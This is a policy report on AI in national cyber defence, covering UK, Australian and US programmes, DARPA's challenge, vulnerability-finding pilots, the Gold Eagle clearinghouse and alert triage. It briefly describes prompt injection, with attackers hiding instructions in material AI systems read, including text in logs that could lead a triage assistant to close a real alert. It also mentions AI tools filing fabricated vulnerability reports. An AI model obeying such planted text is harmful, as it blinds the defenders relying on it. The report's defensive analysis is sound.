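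The forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Both assessments predicted that AI would improve existing methods, and the NCSC's annual review of November 2026 found that none of the AI use seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, a finding highlighted in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) by the trade association techUK. As of July, the NCSC had not detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system, according to Asokan's *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (2026), though the agency can count only the attacks it learns of. The forecast on full automation also looks less likely to hold than it did, since UK AISI has found that the best models can carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by themselves, as Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports.

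techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives two new forecasts for 2028. One is that nation states will be able to use AI in cyber operations. This adds little as techUK words it, because the NCSC had already written in 2024 that attackers of every type, states included, were using AI to some degree. The other is that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will likely involve AI-powered malware. That one is specific enough for an outsider to check.

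### Securing AI: the 2023 guidelines and the research laboratory

Before 2026 the British government's practical work on AI and cyber security was mostly about protecting AI systems. The NCSC and CISA led the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023 with the support of agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, with advice for developers including considering likely attacks before building a system, checking suppliers, protecting the finished model from theft and monitoring its behaviour in use. They are voluntary and do not cover using AI to defend networks.

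Agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand followed in April 2024 with guidance on deploying AI systems securely. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ, 2024) explained in its announcement that AI can be a highly valuable target for attackers. This is especially true of defensive tools, because a program that reads an organisation's security logs and can change its settings would be very useful to an intruder. Britain's NCSC warned in 2025 that attackers could already take over some AI systems by hiding instructions in the material those systems read.

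The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has a wider remit. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (a senior cabinet post), announced it in November 2024. *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) lists four delivery partners: the innovation company Plexal, the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast. According to UKAuthority's *Government sets up Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the government provided £8.22 million and invited industry to add to it, an arrangement it called "catalytic". LASR's government partners include GCHQ, the Foreign Office and the science department. Its *Open Call for Sponsorship*, which gave companies until the end of March 2025 to respond, lists UK AISI as a partner.

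LASR describes its purpose as reducing the security risks "to and from AI", which covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. Defensive use is less prominent, though McFadden raised it at the launch. Nick Marsh's post on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes McFadden as saying that AI "can also create better cyber defence tools".

There is little public information about what LASR has produced. The clearest result is that five Oxford departments took on a first group of ten doctoral students to work on the security of AI and machine learning, according to the University of Oxford. Another Oxford centre agreed to study AI supply chains and how well countries have prepared for cyber attacks, according to the university's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. LASR also aims to commercialise its research, so defensive products may come later. A group of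 trained researchers is a reasonable early return on £8.22 million, but it doesn't provide tools that a water company could install.

### Britain turns to defensive AI

In April 2026 ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber threats. It gave conventional advice, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*: obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and sign up for the NCSC's free early warnings. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three defensive uses of AI that the institute and the NCSC proposed in a joint article: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

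Officials then tried the first of these on the government's own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), held weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to search published government code for flaws. In a month they recorded 407 findings at a computing cost of £13,000, according to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

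That comes to about £32 for each finding, which is cheap, but it excludes the cost of the staff who checked the results by hand. Some of the flaws were already known and had other protections in place, and the centre did not publish how many were new. The code was also convenient to test because it was already public, so teams could send it to an AI company with little further review. That would not be true of the software in a power station. A second phase will extend the work to closed code.

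The centre's main lesson was that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a fixed sequence of checks, and many models at or near the frontier did about equally well. If that holds more widely, defenders could do much of this work without the newest model.

The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme of the same name for "agentic" detection, analysis and response, using AI agents that plan and take actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, called the plan a blueprint for a capability that would be operating within five years and would protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In July the NCSC and DSIT asked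 universities, infrastructure operators, AI companies and security firms to take part. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would defend, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

The plan depends on six capabilities, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* sets out:

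- AI that is reliable enough, and can explain itself well enough, for everyday use on live systems
- agents that take part in national operations while each organisation keeps control of its own
- agents that find and deal with flaws on a scale beyond human staff
- agents that share information between organisations in real time, to spot and contain intruders
- automatic scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses
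- automatic countermeasures across the country, such as blocking known malicious sites

The list mixes research problems with capabilities that already exist. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made this complaint in SecurityBrief UK, noting that the NCSC already scans at national level and that, by its own account, some of the other capabilities need "significant progress in research". He also objected that the plan had no timeline or budget, though GCHQ had given a five-year horizon. Krell sells competing expertise, but his point that an agent cannot fix systems nobody knows are there, such as the forgotten modems on American water controllers, is hard to answer.

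The division of work was clearer by November. According to techUK, the NCSC will provide the central platform and data, and companies will build the defensive tools. techUK names the culture department as the partner, whereas the July announcements named DSIT. Ministers call the shield a "sovereign" capability, yet it relies on frontier AI. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, most British organisations are likely to depend on tools from frontier AI companies in the short term, and reducing that dependence is a long-term problem for government, defence and infrastructure.

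Legal duties are developing separately from the AI programme. Asokan reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would make patching and incident reporting compulsory in energy, transport, health and water. A water company, for example, would have to patch its systems but could choose whether to join Cyber Shield.

### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

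The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published the fullest list of defensive uses on 27 May 2026. It arranged them by the six functions of the Australian government's security manual, which follow a defender's work from planning to recovery:

| Function | Examples of what AI could do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Find inconsistencies in how parts of an organisation rate risks; trace the components in its software |
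| Identify | Use network traffic to find equipment that nobody is monitoring; rank patches by urgency; work out how several minor flaws could combine into a serious attack |
| Protect | Find accounts with more access than they need; search source code for errors in its logic |
| Detect | Learn normal activity and flag departures from it; sort alerts for analysts |
| Respond | Assemble alerts and logs into one account of an incident; propose ways to contain it; draft updates for executives |
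| Recover | Plan the order in which to restore systems; check restored systems against a known good state |

Unlike CISA's 2023 objectives, this list could help an operator decide what to buy. However, the guidance illustrates the uses with three imagined organisations and gives no measurements. The proposed search for hidden equipment would also miss modems that bypass the network, like those in the water attacks.

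The Australian agency openly acknowledged the lack of evidence. It told organisations to test each tool on their own systems because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. An appendix lists questions to ask sellers, including which tasks the AI demonstrably improves compared with methods that don't use AI. Few of the other agencies ask for that comparison so plainly in their documents.

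The agency also said that an AI tool should act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and that a person should approve anything with a large effect. It described a range of AI, from frontier models through ordinary language models to AI features inside existing security products. It advised organisations to build frontier models into their existing tools rather than run them as a separate system.

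In August, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined Australia in issuing this advice. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the four countries' agencies as co-authors, and no American agency. Canada has mostly published on this subject with its allies, and this text is its main statement on defensive AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* highlights better risk ranking and detection, quicker response and less repetitive work.

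In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a shorter statement. The NSA signed it, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The agencies said AI could help organisations find flaws earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. Cyber Daily, a trade publication, reports that they put the basics first and said success "will not come from having the most tools".

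Australia has scheduled security fundamentals ahead of defensive AI. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* told infrastructure operators to identify every internet-facing service daily and remove those they did not need. Advice to government agencies puts the fundamentals in the short term and defensive AI in the medium term, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. New Zealand's position is similar. In June, NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) described effective security controls as still the best defence against the flaws that frontier models uncover.

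### The documents compared

| Document | Date | Defensive uses | Kind of AI expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | November 2023 | None; the subject is protecting AI | Any |
| NCSC near-term assessment | January 2024 | Detecting and sorting attacks; recognising malicious email | Not specified |
| LASR launch | November 2024 | "Better cyber defence tools" | Not specified |
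| NCSC assessment to 2027 | May 2025 | Helping owners and developers to secure systems | Frontier models and narrow tools |
| NCSC article with the AI Security Institute | Undated | Hardening, detection and investigation, response | Frontier models |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, later joint | May and August 2026 | Tasks under six functions | Frontier models, language models and features of existing products |
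| Five Eyes statement | June 2026 | Finding flaws, improving software, monitoring, response | Not specified |
| Cyber Shield plan | July 2026 | Finding and fixing flaws, containing intruders, national scanning and blocking | Agents built on frontier models |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre pilot | 2026 | Finding flaws in government code | Frontier and near-frontier models, with ordinary scanners |

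The NCSC did not specify a type of AI in early 2024, but by 2026 most British documents were written with frontier models in mind.

A common account is that British documents begin with a forecast of the threat and American ones with a list of tasks for agencies. This is true of the best-known pair, since the NCSC's assessments consist of graded predictions and CISA's 2023 roadmap consists of objectives. Like the assessments, the British open letter gives a warning before its advice.

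Cyber Shield lists capabilities to build, while the guidance Britain issued with Australia is organised by the defender's tasks. In the United States, CISA's November 2026 alert started from attacks the agency had seen. NSM-25 is a list of tasks, but its cyber tasks mostly concern attackers.

The remaining difference has more to do with the type of document than with nationality. An intelligence assessment is supposed to predict, while a roadmap is supposed to assign work. The NCSC can draw on secret sources for its assessments, whereas CISA has to protect networks and answer to Congress. A forecast doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the NCSC's 2025 assessment made no one responsible for closing the digital divide it predicted. CISA assigned work in 2023, but without an estimate of which threats were most likely, it had little public basis for ranking its objectives.

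## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

The American, British and Australian lists all include finding software flaws, which has more published results than most other defensive uses of AI. Those results suggest that AI now reports flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. The US government responded in the summer of 2026 with a clearinghouse to sort the reports and a directive on which flaws federal agencies must fix first.

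### From source code to an installed patch

Someone first has to choose which code to examine. Much of the software in a bank or a power company consists of open-source components, which an AI tool can examine without the owner's permission because anyone may read and reuse the code. The program inside a pump controller is harder to examine because the manufacturer usually keeps its source code private. Organisations also need to know what they run. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, the agency's acting associate director for vulnerability management, urged other agencies to keep full inventories of their equipment and require lists of software components from their suppliers. AI can help compile these records, but people still decide which systems matter most.

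The next step is to generate candidate flaws, which two older kinds of tool already do. A static analyser scans code for patterns that often cause trouble, and a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. A language model can follow a value through the code from one function to another, roughly as a human reviewer would, and can also write inputs for a fuzzer. Current AI is strongest at this step. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model on very widely used software to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash the software, into one that let an attacker run their own programs.

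The best proof that a candidate flaw is real is an input that triggers it, such as a file that makes the program write to memory it should not touch. A computer can check this by running the program, so AI tools can prove many memory errors with little help. Judging whether a fault matters for security is harder, because that depends on who could supply the input and what they would gain. If a program crashes only when its own administrator gives it a nonsensical setting, the fault is a bug but probably not a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. His talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

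Stenberg's curl team needs hours or days to assess each report but usually repairs confirmed flaws quickly. For a project like curl, a tool that reliably rules out false reports would therefore save more time than one that drafts patches. Projects with fewer experts may gain more from a drafted patch.

A computer can do part of the work of testing a patch by rerunning the input that triggered the flaw and then running the project's existing tests. These checks miss some of the damage a patch can do. A change of a few lines can break compatibility with other programs, slow the software down or add a new flaw, according to *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, a Czech article on volny.centrum.cz about the pressure on open-source developers. A project maintainer has to understand the patch well enough to foresee those effects.

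Distributing a fix takes coordination, because an early announcement tells attackers about a flaw that nobody can yet fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* is meant to have the agency, the software's supplier and the person who reported the flaw publish at the same time. Even a well-timed release helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI can speed up that comparison. Automated updates deliver fixes well to phones and web browsers, but less well to a component inside another company's product.

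Operators then have to install the patch, and this is often the slowest step. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites two studies of the delay. In one, organisations took an average of about 55 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. In the other, half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. IBM and Red Hat also modelled a flaw in a common Java component and estimated that 285,000 applications would need attention, taking 5.7 million hours of engineering in total, or 20 hours each, even though the patch already exists. A water company may also need to stop a pump before updating its controller.

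### The pilots of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Biden ordered two pilots, one at DHS for civilian systems and one at the Defense Department for national security systems. CISA ran the DHS pilot from late 2023 to early 2024 and supplied the report that DHS delivered to the White House on 26 July 2024, according to CISA's fact sheet *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. The Defense Department had to send the White House a matching report but appears not to have published its findings.

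CISA tested whether products that use AI, including large language models, detect flaws better than products that don't. It included only AI products available by the end of 2023, which it describes by type. JD Supra's *CISA Releases Findings from its AI Pilot Program on Detecting Critical Vulnerabilities* explains that the agency tried them in a controlled environment and in real security assessments of federal partners' networks. The pilot thus dealt largely with scanning tools that assessors already used, and did not attempt to have a model read through the government's source code.

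CISA found that AI was best used to supplement existing tools. MeriTalk quoted the agency as saying that analysts needed "substantial" time to learn the new features, while the improvement "may be negligible". CDO Magazine's *CISA Finds AI's Impact on Federal Cyber Operations to Be Minimal* (2024) reported that the tools sometimes behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

Very little of this assessment of AI's abilities still applies, because the best models of 2026 are far better at finding and repairing software flaws than anything on sale in 2023. The finding about analysts' time still applies more, since the British government's 2026 pilot also depended on staff to set the models' tasks and check the results.

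### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams in the competition had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, then gave each system the code and a ready-made way of running it. The systems earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw and more points for patches that removed it. Wrong or slow answers lowered the score. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed access to their models.

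Seven teams reached the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. According to DARPA, their systems together found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws it had planted and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and supplied patches for 11. These totals pool the work of all seven systems, so a maintainer who ran only one should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

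DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Each task was a piece of code to examine, which could contain several flaws or none, so this isn't the cost of one repair. It also excludes the cost of building the systems, for which DARPA offered about $29.5 million in prizes over the two years. A security expert would charge much more than $152 to review the same code.

The competition covered only the middle steps in getting from source code to an installed patch. DARPA chose the code and supplied the means of running it, and its judges knew where the planted flaws were. No volunteer had to decide whether a report was worth working on, and no operator had to install a patch. The results are strong evidence that software can find, prove and patch many flaws of the kinds DARPA planted, but much weaker evidence of how long a repair takes to reach an operator such as a hospital.

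Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security company Trail of Bits came second and Theori third. All seven teams released their systems as open source, and DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million to encourage their use in software for critical infrastructure.

In 2026 members of Team Atlanta wrote that the published systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure set up for the competition. They have since produced OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on a developer's own machines, and moved their winning system to it. Trail of Bits had already released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. The larger change since the final is that general models now find many flaws without such elaborate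 systems built around them.

### Results on real software in 2026

Three corporate programmes have published enough figures to show where flaws are held up between discovery and repair. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its frontier models to find and fix flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted the results in Anthropic's public ledger, and Infosecurity Magazine reported his count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). GitHub and Microsoft ran a smaller pilot of a system called Codename MDASH on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) described the pilot on GitHub's blog in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, works with maintainers throughout and also develops the patch. Its figures come from OpenAI,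 as reported by CyberScoop and *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit*, an Albanian news report.

| Programme | Candidate flaws | After checking | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,276 distinct flaws judged real | 217 marked as fixed |
| Codename MDASH, to 15 November 2026 | 9,791 | 99 reports, each with a proposed patch | 55 fixed |
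| Patch the Planet | Not given | 661 patches written and tested | 458 accepted by maintainers |

Glasswing has two bottlenecks, validating flaws and getting them fixed. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings, and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In early November, 4,866 of the 5,276 distinct flaws were with maintainers and still not fixed, and only 4% had a recorded fix. Garrity found that Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

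That comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, because many of the reports were only weeks old and a project can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Even so, a 4% repair rate after seven months is low.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were true positives, given the number of duplicates. The ledger held 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Counting duplicates as correct and only withdrawn entries as errors gives 94.3%, so Anthropic probably calculated its figure in a similar way. The claim could then be accurate but still mislead maintainers, because they gain nothing from a second report of the same flaw and only 72% of the entries were both real and new.

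A flaw can also be real without being serious. Stenberg said in November that he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were low-severity ones. curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so its easy flaws have already been found, and most projects would probably see a larger share of serious flaws.

The MDASH pilot went better for the maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft removed duplicates, sorted the rest automatically and had security specialists check what remained. Only about 1% of the candidates reached a maintainer, and the maintainers had fixed more than half of those by mid-November. The attached patches probably helped too. Six projects are a small sample, though, and the published counts don't show how many real flaws the filtering removed.

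Patch the Planet has the highest success rate, with maintainers accepting 69% of its patches. An accepted patch still has to go into a release and reach users. Michael Aiello, who leads OpenAI's work on cyber security, acknowledged that the process had not gone perfectly even in a showcase example, the repair of flaws in the programming language PHP.

These changes have caused a series of different problems for open-source developers. At first curl received many fabricated reports. Stenberg's slides include one describing a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. He ended the project's cash rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. The quality then improved, but the volume stayed high, several people using the same tools sent the same findings, and the better reports took longer to assess. curl stopped accepting security reports during July to give its maintainers a rest and resumed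 on 3 August.

curl is a well-run project with an unusually outspoken maintainer, so it could be an outlier. A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests it isn't. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that large projects receive the most low-quality AI material and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. The foundation announced $12.5 million in grants in March, partly to help with the flood of reports, from donors that include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the money thus comes from the companies whose models produce the reports.

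### A worked example of the bottleneck

Suppose a model files 1,000 reports with a project in one day. Of these, 400 describe real flaws and 600 don't, but they all look equally convincing. If the maintainers can read 20 a day, they need 50 working days to read them all, and on an average day 12 of the 20 are false. A real flaw waits an average of about 25 working days before anyone looks at it, and an attacker with the same model could find it in the meantime.

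Checking reports before they reach the maintainers changes these figures. The checker might be a program that tries to reproduce each flaw, or a second model that looks for reasons why a report is wrong. The table compares two hypothetical checkers against having no check.

| Checking | Reports left to read | Real flaws among them | Working days to read them | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
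| None | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Moderate: removes 540 false reports and 20 real ones | 440 | 380 | 22 | 20 |
| Strict: removes all 600 false reports and 100 real ones | 300 | 300 | 15 | 100 |

The moderate checker more than halves the reading time and discards 5% of the real flaws. The strict checker saves the maintainers another seven days but discards 80 more real flaws. Which is better depends on how serious the discarded flaws are, and the checker may be worst at recognising unusual ones. The same calculation for MDASH shows why GitHub and Microsoft filtered so heavily. At 20 a day, reading its 9,791 candidates would have taken about 490 working days, or nearly two years, while reading its 99 reports takes five days.

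Another remedy is ranking, which discards nothing. If 40 of the 400 real flaws are dangerous and a tool can put those 40 at the top of the pile, the maintainers can read them all in two days. The rest of the pile can stay 50 days long without much harm. This only works if the tool ranks well, and judging danger requires security context, which Stenberg considers AI's weak point.

Better checking also moves the bottleneck from reading to repair. Suppose another group of developers in the project can repair five flaws a day. They would need 76 days to repair the 380 flaws that pass the moderate checker, finishing long after the reading ends on day 22. Now suppose an AI tool drafts a patch for every flaw, the developers can review 20 drafts a day, and 7 in 10 drafts are good, roughly the acceptance rate for Patch the Planet. The developers would take 19 days to review the drafts and 23 more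 to repair the 114 flaws with bad drafts, for a total of 42 days. Drafted patches therefore save more time in this example than better checking alone, though slower review would shrink the gain.

All of this assumes a single batch of reports. If the model files another 1,000 every month, a team without a checker falls further behind each month. Operators still have to install 380 patches.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

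In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) lists the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating scans for software flaws, validating the findings, coordinating repairs and setting priorities for distributing patches.

On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced the order's clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Officials promised that it would reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders in government and industry prioritised information. They said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but did not say how many it had received or how many flaws had been repaired.

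When it announced Gold Eagle, the administration did not say which agency would run the programme from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), described the programme as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything.

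ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes further details that CISA gave in August. Gold Eagle checks each report it receives and looks for duplicates. If the report meets CISA's requirements, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform that CISA operates with Carnegie Mellon University. There, the agency, the software's supplier and the person who found the flaw coordinate the repair and the announcement. People with conventional reports continue to use VINCE directly. Gold Eagle therefore mainly filters reports before they reach the older system, like the checker in the worked example.

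Gazlay said on 28 October that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the incoming submissions. Officials have yet to publish results showing how well this sorting works. Useful figures would include the share of reports it rejects, how many rejected reports turn out to be real, and the time from a report's arrival to a released patch.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle would focus heavily on open-source software, because much infrastructure depends on it and few people check it. This is a sensible priority, but if the programme only passes on validated reports, maintainers will get better reports without any more help with repairs.

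Specialists made similar objections at the launch. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), critics pointed out that coordination doesn't supply the engineers or maintenance windows that repairs require. Luta Security, which advises on vulnerability disclosure, wrote that "vulnerabilities don't resolve just because someone has identified them". It compared a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to act on reports to an organism without a digestive system. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI official now at PwC, had warned in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that organisations could be flooded with technical findings they lack the staff to handle.

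The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, because a national body, unlike any single maintainer, can see that ten companies have reported the same flaw and can tell all of them which flaws attackers are already using.

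A central store of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order contains no public governance structure, reporting mechanism or independent oversight for the clearinghouse. Companies worry about being sued or investigated over what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, but Wiley Rein warned in early September that it was due to expire at the end of that month and that participants might need to rely on contracts instead.

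### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA (2026) issued the directive that Andersen had previewed, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, on 10 June, eight days after Trump's order. It replaces a uniform approach to dangerous flaws with a graded one, in which agencies must repair high-risk flaws quickly but may postpone work on those that pose little risk. CISA gave AI as one reason for the change, because it may help attackers turn a newly published patch into an attack faster.

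Agencies set the urgency of each repair by answering four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations, which matches the 16 tiers that the security company Tenable describes. When all four answers point to danger, the agency has three days to repair the flaw (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). It must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an official catalogue number, so an agency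 only has to determine whether its own system is exposed. Software can do much of the sorting if the agency's inventory is accurate.

For example, an agency has three days to fix a flaw in its public website if criminals are already exploiting it with an automatic tool that takes over the whole server. A flaw in an internal payroll program can wait if nobody has exploited it, attacking it takes manual effort, and an attack would give only partial control. In October, Gazlay defended this approach by saying that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored."

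The method's weakness is that it relies on what people know about a flaw today. A flaw enters CISA's catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, and AI can find flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The rating for control can also be wrong. Gazlay's team used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw into a severe one, so a flaw that an agency put off in June could need a three-day deadline by August. The question about automation helps a little, because it concerns what an attacker could do. CISA would need to revise its answers often as models improve.

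CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. None of the key actions in its announcement requires AI. Agencies have to update their procedures, label every system the public can reach, let CISA scan their networks and confirm their list of internet addresses each quarter. CISA leaves the June order's call for more AI-enabled defensive tools to other programmes.

The directive binds only civilian federal agencies, but it will affect some private companies indirectly because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for providers from the same date. Andersen "strongly encourages" other organisations to take similar action, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

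A water company that used only the four questions could still have missed the danger in Minnesota. The questions rank flaws that have a catalogue number, and a controller with a factory password, connected through a forgotten modem, may have no such flaw. The requirement to list every exposed system would have helped more, if staff knew about the modem.

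## Detecting intrusions and sorting alerts with AI

Patching does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Defenders have to spot what that intruder does next among the millions of harmless events on the same network each day. CISA's published list of its AI uses has more tools for this task than for any other, though most are at an early stage.

### From logs to alerts

Logs are automatic records of events on a computer or network, such as logins, opened files and connections to other machines. After the SolarWinds break-in, when intruders reached government networks through a supplier's software update, officials found that several agencies lacked the logs to investigate it. In a 2021 memo, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to collect far more. OMB replaced that memo in May 2026, conceding that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had been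 impractical for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), applies to every information system that an agency or its contractors run, including any operational technology.

CISA followed in August with a guide to building a logging system. Its main warning, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), is that an agency can connect a source of logs correctly and still find it useless during an attack, because the data may arrive late, have unreliable timestamps or lack important details. These defects also limit any AI that reads the logs, since it can't detect an intrusion from records it hasn't yet received. As a baseline, federal agencies must keep logs searchable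 for six months and retrievable for a year.

Detection software scores each event, or group of related events, by how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to the security operations centre, the team that monitors the network. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also flags more innocent activity.

Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address and copies 40 gigabytes of files to an outside server. A fixed rule, such as "report any outside transfer above 20 gigabytes", would catch this without AI. Three kinds of AI tool would handle it differently.

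A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and of normal activity. It would flag the clerk's account if the copying resembled earlier thefts. Classifiers work well on attacks that resemble their training examples but badly on new kinds of attack. They also perform poorly when an intruder uses only valid passwords and the network's own administrative tools, a tactic called "living off the land".

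An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns what is normal for this clerk or this computer and flags departures. It would flag the hour and the address, but it would do the same if the clerk were travelling and had a deadline. If an intruder was already active while the detector was learning, the detector may treat the intruder's behaviour as normal. In *Sequence-Based Anomaly Detection in Critical Infrastructure Networks*, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory and three universities look at events in sequence, because a series of steps can be abnormal even if each step is ordinary. They trained and tested their models on real network traffic, aiming to detect attacks that use no malware, which fixed rules often miss.

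A language-model assistant usually runs after one of these tools has raised an alert. It might look up the clerk's recent logins, check whether the address belongs to the organisation's own remote-access service, and write a short summary that recommends closing the alert or passing it to a senior analyst. It can handle the untidy mix of text and records that analysts deal with. But it can also invent details, or close a real alert because it finds a plausible innocent explanation. An attacker might also plant instructions for it in a file name or other text that ends up in the logs.

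CISA's logging guide sensibly says agencies should treat anything an AI tool produces as "derived data" and keep it linked to the original record, with enough information for someone to reproduce and challenge the result. If an AI assistant reports that a clerk was using the remote-access service, the evidence is the service's own log, and the analyst should be able to open it.

### What CISA lists

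DHS published its latest annual inventory of AI uses in January 2026. It has 238 entries, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The immigration and border agencies account for more than half of the total. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports 205 active uses, so the other 33 are presumably retired or inactive.

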